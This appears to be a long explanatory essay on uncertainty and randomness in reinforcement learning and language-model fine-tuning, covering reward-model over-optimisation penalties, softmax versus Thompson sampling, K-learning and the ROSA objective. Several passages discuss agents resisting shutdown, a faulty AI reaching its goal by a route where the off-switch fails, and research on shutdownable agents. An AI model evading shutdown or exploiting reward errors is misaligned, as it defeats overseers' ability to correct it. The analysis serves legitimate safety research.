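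The formula also covers simpler rules for ensembles. As β grows, the effective reward approaches the average score, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean gives the exact effective reward only when beliefs are normally distributed. For example, if eight of ten models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. At β = 0.25, the exact effective reward is −0.60, but the variance formula gives −1.48, which is lower than any model's score.

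Pessimism seems to conflict with the linearity argument, in which only the average reward matters. The KL penalty doesn't change that, because it involves no rewards. If 1.0 and 1.2 really are the averages of a correct posterior, then a developer who subtracts a penalty for variance gives up expected reward in exchange for protection against bad cases.

But a network's raw score is usually not a posterior average. Suppose that before scoring, the developer expected rewards to be around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores 1.0 and 1.2 are noisy measurements whose errors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.0. Bayes' rule divides each score by 1 plus its error variance, giving 0.99 and 0.60. The answer with the more precise score now ranks first, even without a variance penalty. In practice, a variance penalty may therefore help partly because it corrects scores that were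 too high.

The same belief can also justify a bonus for uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens* also considers the fine-tuned policy as a Bayesian posterior and averages the evidence exp(r/β) over the uncertain reward. For normal beliefs this gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β), which is 1.7 for the uncertain answer at β = 1. The same answer with the same uncertainty therefore has an effective reward of 0.7, 1.2 or 1.7, depending on the objective.

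### Experiments with uncertainty penalties

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model against several kinds of reward model, each trained on half of their preference data. They used the other half to train a separate reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. When the language model was fine-tuned against a standard reward model, its scores from the stand-in began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall slightly. A distributional reward model with an uncertainty penalty delayed it until around 3,000 steps and also gave the highest peak score.

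The delay was substantial, but the fall still happened. The stand-in was itself a reward model trained on the same kind of data, so the test would miss any errors that both models shared. The uncertainty estimates also did little to improve the reward model's accuracy. On the hardest chat comparisons in a standard benchmark, it picked the better answer 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

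Banerjee and Gopalan limit how far the policy can move from the reference policy, with a stricter limit for answers whose rewards are uncertain. In a simulation with 1,000 possible answers and reward variances between 3 and 100, their method reduced risk but barely changed the average reward. Across repeated trials, the standard deviation of the true reward fell from 0.13 with an ordinary limit to 0.04 with theirs, while the average went from 4.643 to 4.644. The method helped much less when all the rewards were similarly uncertain. With variances between 70 and 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

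Their formula for the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/(βσ²)), where β is a constant set by the limit and σ² measures uncertainty about the reward. Taken literally, this means that greater uncertainty makes an answer with a negative reward more likely, because it brings the exponent closer to zero. The result therefore depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which people's comparisons can't determine.

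### Whether softmax prevents over-optimisation

Some contributors to online AI alignment forums argue that sampling already solves much of this problem. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action (argmax) tends to pick whichever action it has overestimated most. They argue that an agent that handles uncertainty properly would follow a rule closer to softmax. On this view, estimates of the distant future are so uncertain that small errors in the reward function have little effect, and the agent mainly keeps its options open.

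Softmax reduces overestimation compared with argmax. Suppose an agent chooses from 20,000 answers that are all truly worth 1. Its estimates have a standard error of 0.1 for half of the answers and 1.0 for the other half. With argmax, the agent will almost certainly pick an answer from the less certain half and overestimate its value by nearly 4 points. With softmax at temperature 1, it will overestimate the value of the answer it picks by about 0.6 points on average.

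But softmax ignores how much evidence supports each score. Because it uses an exponential, an overestimate also raises an answer's weight more than an equal underestimate lowers it. In the example, the poorly known half of the answers gets 62% of the probability, although its answers are no better. Subtracting σ²/(2T) from each score brings that share back to 50%. This is the pessimistic penalty with the temperature T in place of β.

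Raising the temperature to 5 also brings the share close to 50%, but it makes the agent more likely to choose an answer that is certainly worse. An answer that is certainly 5 points worse than another would be 37% as likely to be chosen as the better one, compared with 0.7% at temperature 1.

Other contributors replied that softmax would not help when a flawed reward function produces a large gap in scores. At temperature 1, an agent that rates staying on 20 points above shutting down will shut down about two times in a billion. This reply seems right. Random errors in estimates may partly cancel out over a long plan, but a mistake in the reward function can affect every estimate in the same direction, and the agent may be confident in all of them. The linearity argument also counts against the claim that handling uncertainty properly leads to softmax. An agent that maximises expected reward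 averages over its uncertainty and then takes the action with the highest average.

### Whose uncertainty it is

A designer may be unsure what users want and still build a system that is certain about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who knows from market research how customers' preferences vary, and who programs a robot for a customer it has never met. The robot gets a noisy indication of what this customer wants. It produces the most value when its uncertainty about the customer's preferences matches the true posterior. The designer could make the robot defer to the customer more by programming it to treat the indication as less reliable than it is, but the robot would then choose worse actions to propose. This loss grows with the number of available actions.

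In fine-tuning, the uncertainty usually belongs to the reward model, and the developer uses it only during training. With β at 1 in the earlier example, the pessimistic policy gives the uncertain answer 42.7% of the time. A reward model that assigned the two answers rewards of 0.995 and 0.700 with no uncertainty would lead to the same policy. The training objective doesn't require the finished policy to represent which rewards were in doubt. The policy may avoid answers that looked risky during training and still have no tendency to ask a question or wait for approval in a new case.

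The agent in the off-switch game, by contrast, uses its own uncertainty when it decides. A designer who doubts that this uncertainty is right can install a switch that doesn't depend on it. In one version of Carey's example, the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown command. The person can then order the safe path first and a shutdown if the AI disobeys. This gives 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it has the sign error, for an average of 0.9. In another version, the faulty AI reaches its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, and the average is negative again.

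## Randomness that comes from uncertainty: Thompson sampling against softmax

The argument that randomising never helps assumed that the agent had nothing more to learn. An agent that faces the same choice many times, and sees what each action pays, can gain from trying an action that currently looks worse, because the result may improve its later choices. Thompson sampling, the hypothesis sampler's method, is one of the oldest ways of doing this. The agent repeats four steps:

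1. Start from the posterior over hypotheses about what the actions are worth.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random, with the probability that the posterior gives it.
3. Take the action that is best under that hypothesis.
4. Observe the result, update the posterior and return to step 2.

Under Thompson sampling, the agent picks each action with the probability that that action is the best one, given the evidence so far. The method has no temperature to set, and its choices automatically become less random as the posterior narrows.

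In the earlier example, the Thompson sampler and the softmax sampler both chose A 73% of the time. Suppose each agent now sees 25 more results from each action, and the estimates stay at 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. Single results vary around an action's true value with a standard deviation of 1. For normal beliefs, Bayes' rule adds precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The Thompson sampler began with a precision of 1/0.574², or about 3, for each action, which is equivalent to about three results. Another 25 results raise the precision to about 28, so the standard deviation falls from 0.574 to 0.189. The difference between the draws for A and B now has a standard deviation of 0.267, and A's draw is higher 97% of the time. With 100 more results from each action, the figure would be 99.98%.

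The softmax sampler's scores are still 1.0 and 0.5 and its temperature is still 0.5, so it keeps choosing A 73% of the time. Over the next 100 choices, it would lose about 13 points compared with always choosing A, while the Thompson sampler would lose at most 1.5.

The Thompson sampler's choices become less random only if their results reduce its uncertainty. If the guest never comments on the restaurant, the diner learns nothing about the guest's tastes by going out. A Thompson sampler in that position would keep choosing at random indefinitely, and on average it would do worse than the averager at every meal.

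### Equal averages, unequal evidence

Moerland and colleagues compare two cases in which the average values are the same and only the evidence differs. In both, the agent's posterior has a mean of 0 for the first action and 2 for the second. In one case both standard deviations are 1. In the other, the agent knows much less about the first action, and its standard deviation is 5. The table gives the probability of choosing the first action:

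| Rule | Both standard deviations 1 | First action's standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8% | 35% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 12% | 12% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |

The change affects only the Thompson sampler, because the other two rules use the means alone. For this reason, Moerland and colleagues warn against reading softmax probabilities as a measure of uncertainty.

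However, Thompson sampling does not specifically favour the action that the agent knows least about. With two actions and normal beliefs, only the combined uncertainty matters. If the standard deviation of 5 belonged to the second action instead, the agent would still choose the first one 35% of the time. It would then take a well-understood and apparently worse action more often, and learn little from it.

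### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes a problem in which ignoring the evidence can stop an agent from learning at all. The agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. It knows that the first always pays 1 and that every action from the third onwards pays slightly less, 1 − ε. The second action pays a fixed amount, either +2 or −2. The agent considers the two equally likely and could find out which is correct by trying the action once.

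With 100 actions, ε at 0.01 and a temperature of 1, softmax rarely tries the unknown action. That action has an average payoff of 0, so its weight is e⁰, or 1. The first action has a weight of 2.72, and the other 98 have 2.69 each, about 264 in total. The unknown action's probability is therefore 1/267, or about 0.4%, and the agent needs 267 rounds on average to try it once. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the probability to about one in two million. Raising the temperature can't bring it above 1%, which is the probability when all actions are equally likely.

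Half the time, the Thompson sampler draws the hypothesis "+2" and tries the unknown action. Otherwise it takes the first action, learns nothing, and draws again in the next round. On average, it learns the unknown action's value after two rounds.

The usual measure of success in such problems is regret, the total shortfall in reward compared with an agent that knew the best action from the start. If the unknown action gives +2, the Thompson sampler takes the first action once on average before trying the unknown one, and so loses 1 on average. If it gives −2, trying it once loses 3. The average regret is therefore 2. An agent that tried the unknown action in the first round would have a regret of 0 or 3, averaging 1.5. No method does better when there are more than three rounds. The averager, which compares 0 with 1 and never tries the unknown action, loses 1 in every round if the true reward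 is +2.

So the best policy here is deterministic, and it takes the uncertain action to learn about it. O'Donoghue and colleagues explain that computing such a plan means considering everything the agent might do and see in future, which is infeasible in all but the simplest problems. Thompson sampling is an approximation that takes less computation because it considers only the evidence so far.

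Softmax also makes poor use of what the agent learns. If the agent discovers that the unknown action gives a reward of 2 and keeps its temperature at 1, it chooses that action only 2.7% of the time, because the 98 mediocre actions together still have most of the probability.

### Lowering the temperature as the agent learns

A developer can lower the temperature over time. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.144 in the first example, the softmax sampler would choose A 97% of the time as well. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, asked whether lowering the temperature on a schedule can replace an uncertainty estimate ("Boltzmann exploration" is another name for softmax sampling). They found that if the temperature falls too slowly, the agent keeps taking worse actions long after it has estimated their values accurately. If it falls too fast, the agent can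 stop choosing a good action after a few unlucky results.

For example, suppose a meal at B is always worth 0.5, while a meal at A is worth 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, so A is better on average. The diner has been to each restaurant once, and the meal at A was bad, so the estimates are 0 for A and 0.5 for B. If the temperature in round t is 1/(4 ln t), the probability of going to A is 1/(1 + t²), which is 10% in round 3 and 1% in round 10. The chance that the diner never goes back to A is about 68%. The estimate for A is based on one meal, but softmax would give A the same probability if the estimate were based on a thousand.

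Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that for every schedule that cools faster than 1/(2 ln t) from the beginning, there is a problem like this one on which the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also give a schedule that works, which holds the temperature constant for an initial period and then lowers it. But setting it requires knowing the number of rounds and the gap between the best action and the others, and a developer who knew the gap would already know much of what the agent is supposed to learn. They present their negative result as ruling out every schedule that moves in one direction, which seems too strong because the temperature in their working schedule never rises.

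Softmax sampling is the same as adding Gumbel noise of one size to every score and choosing the action with the highest total. Their fix multiplies each action's noise by C/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and C is a constant. An action with 4 tries then gets ten times as much noise as one with 400. In the restaurant example, A's noise stays at full size until the diner returns, so the diner eventually does. This method doesn't require knowing the gap in advance, and its regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The regret of the best methods grows slightly more slowly, with the logarithm itself.

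When the agent has tried every action n times, the repaired rule is a softmax with temperature C/√n. Otherwise, its probabilities don't follow the softmax formula.

### Control as inference

A well-known line of work describes softmax policies as the result of Bayesian inference, which makes them sound like policies based on uncertainty. Levine's derivation, described earlier, rests on three premises: each step is "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward, every action is equally likely beforehand, and every step turned out to be optimal. Bayes' rule then gives the softmax policy. (Rewards must be zero or negative for the exponential to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them ensures that.)

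The conclusion does follow from the premises. O'Donoghue and colleagues object to what it seems to mean. A reader would expect a posterior over optimal actions to be the agent's probability that each action is the best one, but the formula gives something else. An agent that is unsure of its rewards can put only their averages into the first premise, and the strength of the evidence behind them is lost. In the problem with 100 actions, the two sets of probabilities are far apart:

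| Action | Agent's probability that it is optimal | "Posterior" at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First action (pays 1) | 50% | 1.0% |
| Unknown action (pays +2 or −2) | 50% | 0.4% |
| The other 98 together (each pays 0.99) | 0% | 98.6% |

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue make the same criticism in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) and add that agents built this way take actions that have no chance of being optimal. That happens here in more than 98% of rounds.

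One reply is that the framework was meant for planning in systems whose workings are known, where there is no uncertainty for a posterior to represent. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept much of this. They say the link between control and inference is useful in known systems, the framework's "probabilities" can be treated as dummy variables in a calculation, and the resulting algorithms can work extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty.

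But the reply only partly fits Levine's tutorial, which describes the dynamics of the environment as generally unknown and lists a natural exploration strategy among the framework's advantages. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the framework as a way of computing policies, including the maximum-entropy policies described earlier. It is a reason not to rely on the framework to explore an unfamiliar environment, and not to read its action probabilities as degrees of confidence.

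### K-learning: a softmax that carries uncertainty

A small change to the calculation brings the missing uncertainty in. Ordinary softmax takes the average value of an action and exponentiates it. K-learning, which O'Donoghue proposed in 2018, exponentiates first and then averages over the posterior, so an action's weight is

E[exp(Q/T)]

The exponential function curves upwards, so high possible values raise this average more than low ones lower it. An uncertain action therefore gets more weight than a certain one with the same mean. For normal beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², the result is a softmax over the scores μ + σ²/(2T). The term σ²/(2T) is the bonus for uncertainty described earlier as the alternative to a pessimistic penalty.

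For the unknown action in the 100-action problem, the weight is the average of exp(2/T) and exp(−2/T). Its probability under the two rules is:

| Temperature | Ordinary softmax | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.007% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 99% |

Lowering the temperature makes the ordinary softmax agent avoid the unknown action but makes the K-learning agent seek it out. The K-learning agent computes its temperature from the posterior by minimising T ln Σ E[exp(Q/T)], an optimistic estimate of the best action's value. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' version of the problem, this gives a temperature of about 0.1 and a 94% probability of choosing the unknown action. Once the agent has tried that action, nothing remains uncertain, so the minimising temperature falls to zero and the agent takes the better action from then on.

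The same calculation applies to the example with A and B. With about three observations' worth of evidence on each action, K-learning sets the temperature at 0.53. After 25 more, it sets it at 0.23. The two actions are equally uncertain, so their bonuses cancel out and the whole change in behaviour comes from the temperature. The table compares how often each rule chooses A, with C set to 1 for the shrinking Gumbel noise:

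| Rule | At the start | After 25 more results from each action |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax at temperature 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Thompson sampling | 73% | 97% |
| Shrinking Gumbel noise | 70% | 93% |
| K-learning | 72% | 90% |

K-learning's final step is a softmax, but the amount of randomness does depend on what the agent knows. Telling whether uncertainty affected a softmax policy therefore requires knowing how the agent arrived at its scores and temperature.

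Even so, the probability that K-learning chooses an action is not its confidence that the action is best. The agent that tries the unknown action 94% of the time gives it only a 50% chance of being the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a limit on how much the two probabilities can differ. This limit ensures that the agent will eventually take any action that might be optimal, but it allows gaps as large as this one.

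In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) adapts the method to policy gradients. The training objective adds a bonus for uncertainty to the usual entropy bonus. He argues that the entropy bonus alone produces only "local dithering", small random departures from the current policy, and that the two bonuses together guarantee efficient exploration. The method also avoids drawing a complete hypothesis from the posterior, which is usually the hardest part of Thompson sampling.

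### A posterior over whole policies

In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) proposes a posterior over complete deterministic policies that weights each policy by the exponential of its average total reward. Tolpin leaves out the "optimal" variables and the entropy bonus, and describes the resulting randomness as uncertainty about which deterministic policy is preferable.

Tolpin shows that in a one-step problem, the result is exactly the softmax of the average rewards, so O'Donoghue and colleagues' criticism seems to apply here too. Given the average rewards in the 100-action problem, the formula would again give the unknown action a probability of 0.4%. Tolpin could fairly answer that he assumes a fixed model of the environment, so he isn't addressing an agent that doesn't know an action's reward.

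It is still unclear what uncertainty the posterior represents. Tolpin treats the size of the rewards as expressing how strongly one policy is preferable to another. For restaurants with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the posterior gives the second a probability of 24.5%. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, that probability falls to about 1 in 22,000, although nobody has learned anything about the restaurants. The formula includes no observations, so what the agent sees can narrow the distribution only by changing the estimated rewards. A designer with doubts could choose rewards that express them, but those doubts would have to come from outside the calculation.

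Tolpin's policies differ from softmax sampling in longer tasks. In his example, one action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and returns the agent to the same choice half the time. The posterior assigns a probability of 73% to the policy that takes the reward. An agent with an entropy bonus takes it only 55% of the time, because returning to the choice lets it collect more entropy. A deterministic policy that passes up the reward once will pass it up at every return.

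Tolpin's program, however, learns an approximate probability for each action in each situation and draws a new action at every step, rather than committing to one policy. With exact probabilities in the example, an agent that redrew at each return would collect the reward 84% of the time, compared with 73% for one that drew a policy and kept to it.

### Why the agent should keep one hypothesis for a whole episode

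Redrawing helped in that example, but it is disastrous when finding something out takes many steps in a row. Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a chain of situations that ends in a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. At each point the agent can move on, at a tiny cost, or leave for nothing. It learns which reward is there only by reaching the end. Suppose that takes 20 moves:

| How the agent chooses | Average number of episodes before it reaches the end |
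|---|---|
| Plans to find out | 1 |
| Draws one hypothesis per episode | 2 |
| Draws a new hypothesis at every step | About 1 million |
| Chooses by softmax | About 1 million |

An agent that keeps one hypothesis for the whole episode goes all the way half the time and otherwise leaves at once. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step goes all the way only if it draws "+1" 20 times in a row, which has a probability of one in 2²⁰.

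At each step, moving on is the best action with a probability of exactly 50%, and the agent that redraws moves on with a probability of 50%, so it doesn't misjudge any single step. But in about half of all episodes it moves on and then leaves before the end, which is wrong under both hypotheses. In nearly all the others it leaves at once. Matching each choice to the agent's confidence therefore doesn't ensure a sensible sequence of choices.

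Tarbouriech and colleagues show that an agent can also behave consistently without keeping one hypothesis, if it takes its own earlier moves into account at each step. Moving on once makes sense only if the end is worth +1, so from then on the agent should move on every time. This agent also needs two episodes on average. The exact probabilities it needs are usually infeasible to calculate, so Tarbouriech and colleagues developed an approximation that sets the uncertainty bonus and the amount of randomness separately for each action in each situation. In the chain, an agent using this approximation goes straight to the end in the first episode.

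DeepSea, a standard test of this ability, is a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left, falls one row at each step and moves one column left or right. Moving right incurs a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to move right every time to reach it. An agent that moves at random takes around 2ᴺ episodes to find the reward.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, K-learning and soft Q-learning on DeepSea, first with tables of values and then with small neural networks. In both cases, the number of episodes that Thompson sampling and K-learning needed grew manageably with the size of the grid. Soft Q-learning, which chooses by softmax over values that include an entropy bonus, failed to learn on larger grids. On a wider set of tests, Thompson sampling and K-learning scored about equally overall, and soft Q-learning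 did much worse on tasks that need efficient exploration. It also did worse on some basic tasks, which they attributed to a relatively high temperature tuned for DeepSea. These problems were built to expose poor exploration, so the results are weaker evidence of how the methods compare on ordinary tasks.

Moerland and colleagues tested agents on a chain where the correct action at each step was set at random beforehand. Epsilon-greedy agents learned nothing, even when the chain was short, while agents using Thompson sampling on their estimated uncertainty did much better. The difference was smaller on standard control tasks such as balancing a pole, where epsilon-greedy agents generally did reasonably well. Epsilon-greedy agents also solved the chain when the correct action was the same at every step. Moerland and colleagues think this version is too easy for a neural network, because a network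 tends to generalise from one situation to the next and can come to prefer the same action everywhere.

### Ensembles and randomised value functions

Thompson sampling requires a draw from the posterior over action values, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network. Researchers therefore use substitutes that produce a random set of value estimates, known as a randomised value function. The agent draws one at the start of each episode and acts greedily on it throughout.

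The best-known substitute is an ensemble. The developer trains perhaps 20 networks, each on a different random resampling of the agent's experience, and the agent picks one network at random for each episode. The networks should disagree more about situations where there is less data. But this often fails when rewards are rare. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) explains that every network then trains on experience that contains no reward, so the networks tend to agree even about situations the agent has never visited.

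Randomised prior functions address this by adding a second network to each member of the ensemble. This second network has random weights that never change, and the member's estimate is the sum of the two outputs. Suppose the fixed network gives some action a value of 0.8. If the agent has seen that the action is worth 0, training pushes the other network's output to −0.8, so the sum is right. If the agent has never tried the action, nothing cancels the 0.8. Each member has a different fixed network, so their estimates for untried actions still differ. O'Donoghue and colleagues used an ensemble of this kind for their neural-network version of Thompson sampling.

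Vashishtha's 2026 method avoids the computation of running many networks by using only one. Before each episode, the program mixes the agent's past experience with invented experience, gives each item a random weight, trains the network briefly on the mixture and freezes it until the episode ends. The random weights and invented items make the network's value estimates differ from one episode to the next. As real evidence accumulates, the invented items affect the estimates less.

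Vashishtha tested this on a DeepSea grid with 20 rows. The single network learned the best policy in all ten runs, after 602 episodes on average, while an ensemble of 20 trained networks and 20 fixed ones needed 5,210. On a grid with 50 rows, the single network needed about 1,925 episodes, where random movement would take around 10¹⁵. A third method, which estimates uncertainty only in the network's last layer, never solved the 20-row grid. Vashishtha's explanation is that this method treats the features computed by the earlier layers as known.

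These figures are impressive, but they come from one researcher's tests of his own method, and uncertainty may not be the only reason for them. The invented experience contains rewards drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so unvisited squares look far better than they usually are, and the agent has a strong incentive to visit them. Without the invented experience, the method failed in all ten runs. The program must also be given the largest possible reward and a list of all the squares on the grid, which are easy to provide in DeepSea but may not be in other settings.

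Its randomness doesn't exactly follow a posterior either. A strict calculation would reduce the weight of the invented experience with every step the agent takes. Vashishtha found that this would make the weight negligible during the thousands of early steps without any reward, so the program reduces it according to how surprising each observation is for the network. How much the agent varies its behaviour therefore depends on this rule as well as on the amount of evidence.

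Other methods, such as adding random noise to the network's weights, keep behaviour consistent within an episode without estimating uncertainty. O'Donoghue notes that these methods do poorly on DeepSea, although some have shown promising results elsewhere. He adds that several of the most impressive achievements of deep reinforcement learning relied on simple dithering for exploration. An agent can learn a great deal without estimating its uncertainty when rewards are frequent enough to find by chance.

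## When a random policy is the best policy

Outside exploration, none of the agents described so far could raise its expected reward by acting at random. A standard theorem explains why, and GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1994 textbook by Puterman. In a typical decision problem, at least one of the best policies is deterministic if three conditions hold:

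1. The agent sees everything about its situation that affects what happens next.
2. What happens next depends only on that situation and on the action.
3. The aim is to maximise the expected total of one known reward function.

By the linearity argument, a best policy can randomise only between equally good actions. The agent can therefore always choose the same one of them in each situation without doing worse, which makes the policy deterministic. When one of the argument's conditions fails, a random policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one.

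### Two places that look alike

The first condition can fail when an agent has no memory. Suppose a diner is equally likely to start at either end of a dark corridor three squares long, with the restaurant in the middle. The two ends look the same. The diner has to step right from the left end and left from the right end. A step the wrong way hits a wall.

| Policy | Average number of steps | Arrives within five steps |
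|---|---|---|
| Always step left | Never arrives from the left end | 50% |
| Step left or right with equal probability | 2 | 97% |
| Remember the last step and turn round after hitting a wall | 1.5 | 100% |

Without memory, a diner with a deterministic policy who steps the wrong way once will do so forever, because everything looks the same after each failed step. Choosing steps at random avoids this without memory, but a diner who can remember the last step can do even better with a deterministic policy.

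The diner knows exactly what the meal is worth and is unsure only about which end of the corridor they are at. That uncertainty alone is no reason to randomise. If the diner had time for only one step, going left, going right and tossing a coin would each succeed half the time.

The best probabilities don't necessarily match the diner's beliefs either. Suppose the diner starts at the left end 80% of the time and steps right with probability p. The average number of steps is then 0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of 1.8 at p = 2/3. A diner who matched the odds by stepping right 80% of the time would need 2 steps on average.

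### Opponents who can predict

In rock-paper-scissors the second condition fails, because the result also depends on how well the opponent can predict the player. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone, because any move the opponent makes beats one of the three, loses to another and ties with the third. Game theorists call such a random policy a mixed strategy. An opponent can exploit any other probabilities. For example, if the player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

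Now suppose the stake doubles whenever rock wins. The only probabilities that still guarantee breaking even on average are 25% for rock, 50% for paper and 25% for scissors. A win with rock pays more than before, but the player chooses rock less often and favours paper, which beats it. Against an opponent with the same probabilities, all three moves have an expected value of zero, so an observer who inferred values from how often the player chose each move would wrongly conclude that paper was worth most to the player.

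Even a player who is certain of the rules and the stakes can be right to act randomly, but only while the opponent might adapt. Against someone who always plays rock, the theorem applies again and the best policy is to play paper every time.

### Several reward functions and several attempts

GX-Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose a training objective that drops the third condition. They call it ROSA, short for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions". The developer supplies a probability distribution ρ over reward functions instead of a single one. In each round of training, the policy produces n actions independently, and the main version of the objective scores the set by its best member:

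J(π) = E[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))]

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are the sampled actions, R is a reward function drawn from ρ, and the average covers both kinds of draw.

Suppose an assistant recommends restaurants to the guest from the earlier example, who is now equally likely to want quiet (A is worth 1 and B is worth 0) or noise (the reverse). The assistant draws two recommendations, and the guest takes the better one. If the assistant picks A with probability p, a guest who wants quiet is disappointed only when both draws are B, which has a probability of (1 − p)². A guest who wants noise is disappointed with probability p². The score is therefore

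½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²] = ½ + p(1 − p)

Always recommending A scores 0.5, as does always recommending B, while an even split scores 0.75.

Randomizing helps here only because the assistant doesn't know what the guest wants and is scored on the better of two recommendations. If it knew that the guest wanted quiet, it would score 1 by always recommending A, and any chance of drawing B could only lower that score. If it didn't know but could make only one recommendation, every policy would score 0.5, by the linearity argument. The same would happen if the objective averaged the two rewards instead of taking the higher.

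The result also depends on drawing the recommendations independently. An assistant that could plan them together would offer one of each every time and score 1. As in the corridor, randomness makes up for missing information, because each recommendation is drawn without information about the other. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss an alternative method in which a model writes several answers in one output, so that it can deliberately make later answers different from earlier ones. This requires longer outputs and a model that can follow a strict format.

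When m reward functions are equally likely and each gives 1 to a different action and 0 to the rest, the best policy for two or more samples provably gives each of those actions a probability of 1/m. An action with probability p appears at least once among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises more and more slowly as p grows. Moving probability from a more likely action to a less likely one therefore raises the average chance that the rewarded action is among the samples, until all the probabilities are equal.

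When the reward functions are not equally likely, the best policy also depends on the number of samples. Their formula gives these results for three reward functions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Samples | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 61% | 35% | 3% |
| 8 | 38% | 33% | 29% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the resulting variety as calibrated to uncertainty about the reward. The frequencies equal the beliefs when there are two reward functions and two samples, but in the table the same beliefs lead to three different policies, none of which matches them. To work out the beliefs from the frequencies, one would also need to know n.

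### How ROSA differs from an entropy bonus

Unlike ROSA, an entropy bonus gives some probability to every action, however bad. Suppose the guest wants quiet with probability 0.55 and noise with probability 0.45, and a third restaurant, D, is worth 0 to either kind of guest:

| Objective | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, temperature 1 | 40% | 36% | 23% |
| Entropy bonus, temperature 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% |
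| Entropy bonus, temperature 0.01 | Almost 100% | 0.005% | Almost 0% |
| ROSA, two samples | 55% | 45% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes the bad restaurant, but it also removes B, which is nearly as good a guess as A. ROSA avoids this trade-off because adding D to a set never improves the set's best option. But ROSA requires more information than an entropy bonus, which works with a single reward function. A developer who uses ROSA has to say which reward functions are possible and how likely each one is.

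GX-Chen and colleagues also claim that ROSA gains variety without giving up expected reward. This is true when the reward functions are equally likely and each favours its own action, because every mixture of those actions then has the same average reward, but it is not true in general. Suppose again that the guest is equally likely to want quiet or noise, and that the assistant can also recommend C, a restaurant with a quiet room next to a busy bar, which is worth 0.7 to either guest. With two samples, the best ROSA policy recommends A and B 30% of the time each and C 40% of the time. The better of its two recommendations is worth 0.79 on average, compared with 0.7 for always recommending C. But if the guest sees only one recommendation, the ROSA policy averages 0.58, still compared with 0.7 for C. The randomness is worthwhile only if someone will look at several answers and can recognise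 the best.

### Experiments with ROSA

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network to write sequences of whole numbers under two reward functions, one the negative of the other. One favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured numbers with the opposite parity. The two rewards always averaged to zero, so ordinary policy-gradient training learned nothing. With ROSA, the network learned to produce both kinds of sequence, each about half the time.

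They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with four reward functions. Each function gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer within its own length range. The ranges went from under 400 characters to more than 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as ordinary training did.

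A third test dealt with unreliable rewards. Eight automatic judges marked each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA handled the errors better than ordinary training and two pessimistic methods, one using the lowest of the eight rewards and the other using their average minus their standard deviation. On unseen competition problems, the model trained with ROSA was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. That measure suits ROSA, which trains for the best of several answers, and the results come from a single small model.

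Only the test with judges involved real doubt about which reward function was right. In the test with lengths, the developers knew all four reward functions and wanted some answers of each kind, so the "distribution over reward functions" described the mixture they wanted. The training method is the same in both cases, and the finished policy may look the same.

### Training agents to choose at random about shutdown

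Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use randomness to try to create agents that don't resist being shut down. An agent can often achieve more in a longer run, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. They therefore train agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths.

They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

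Their main test uses a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The training groups runs into series of 64 and multiplies the reward in each run by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

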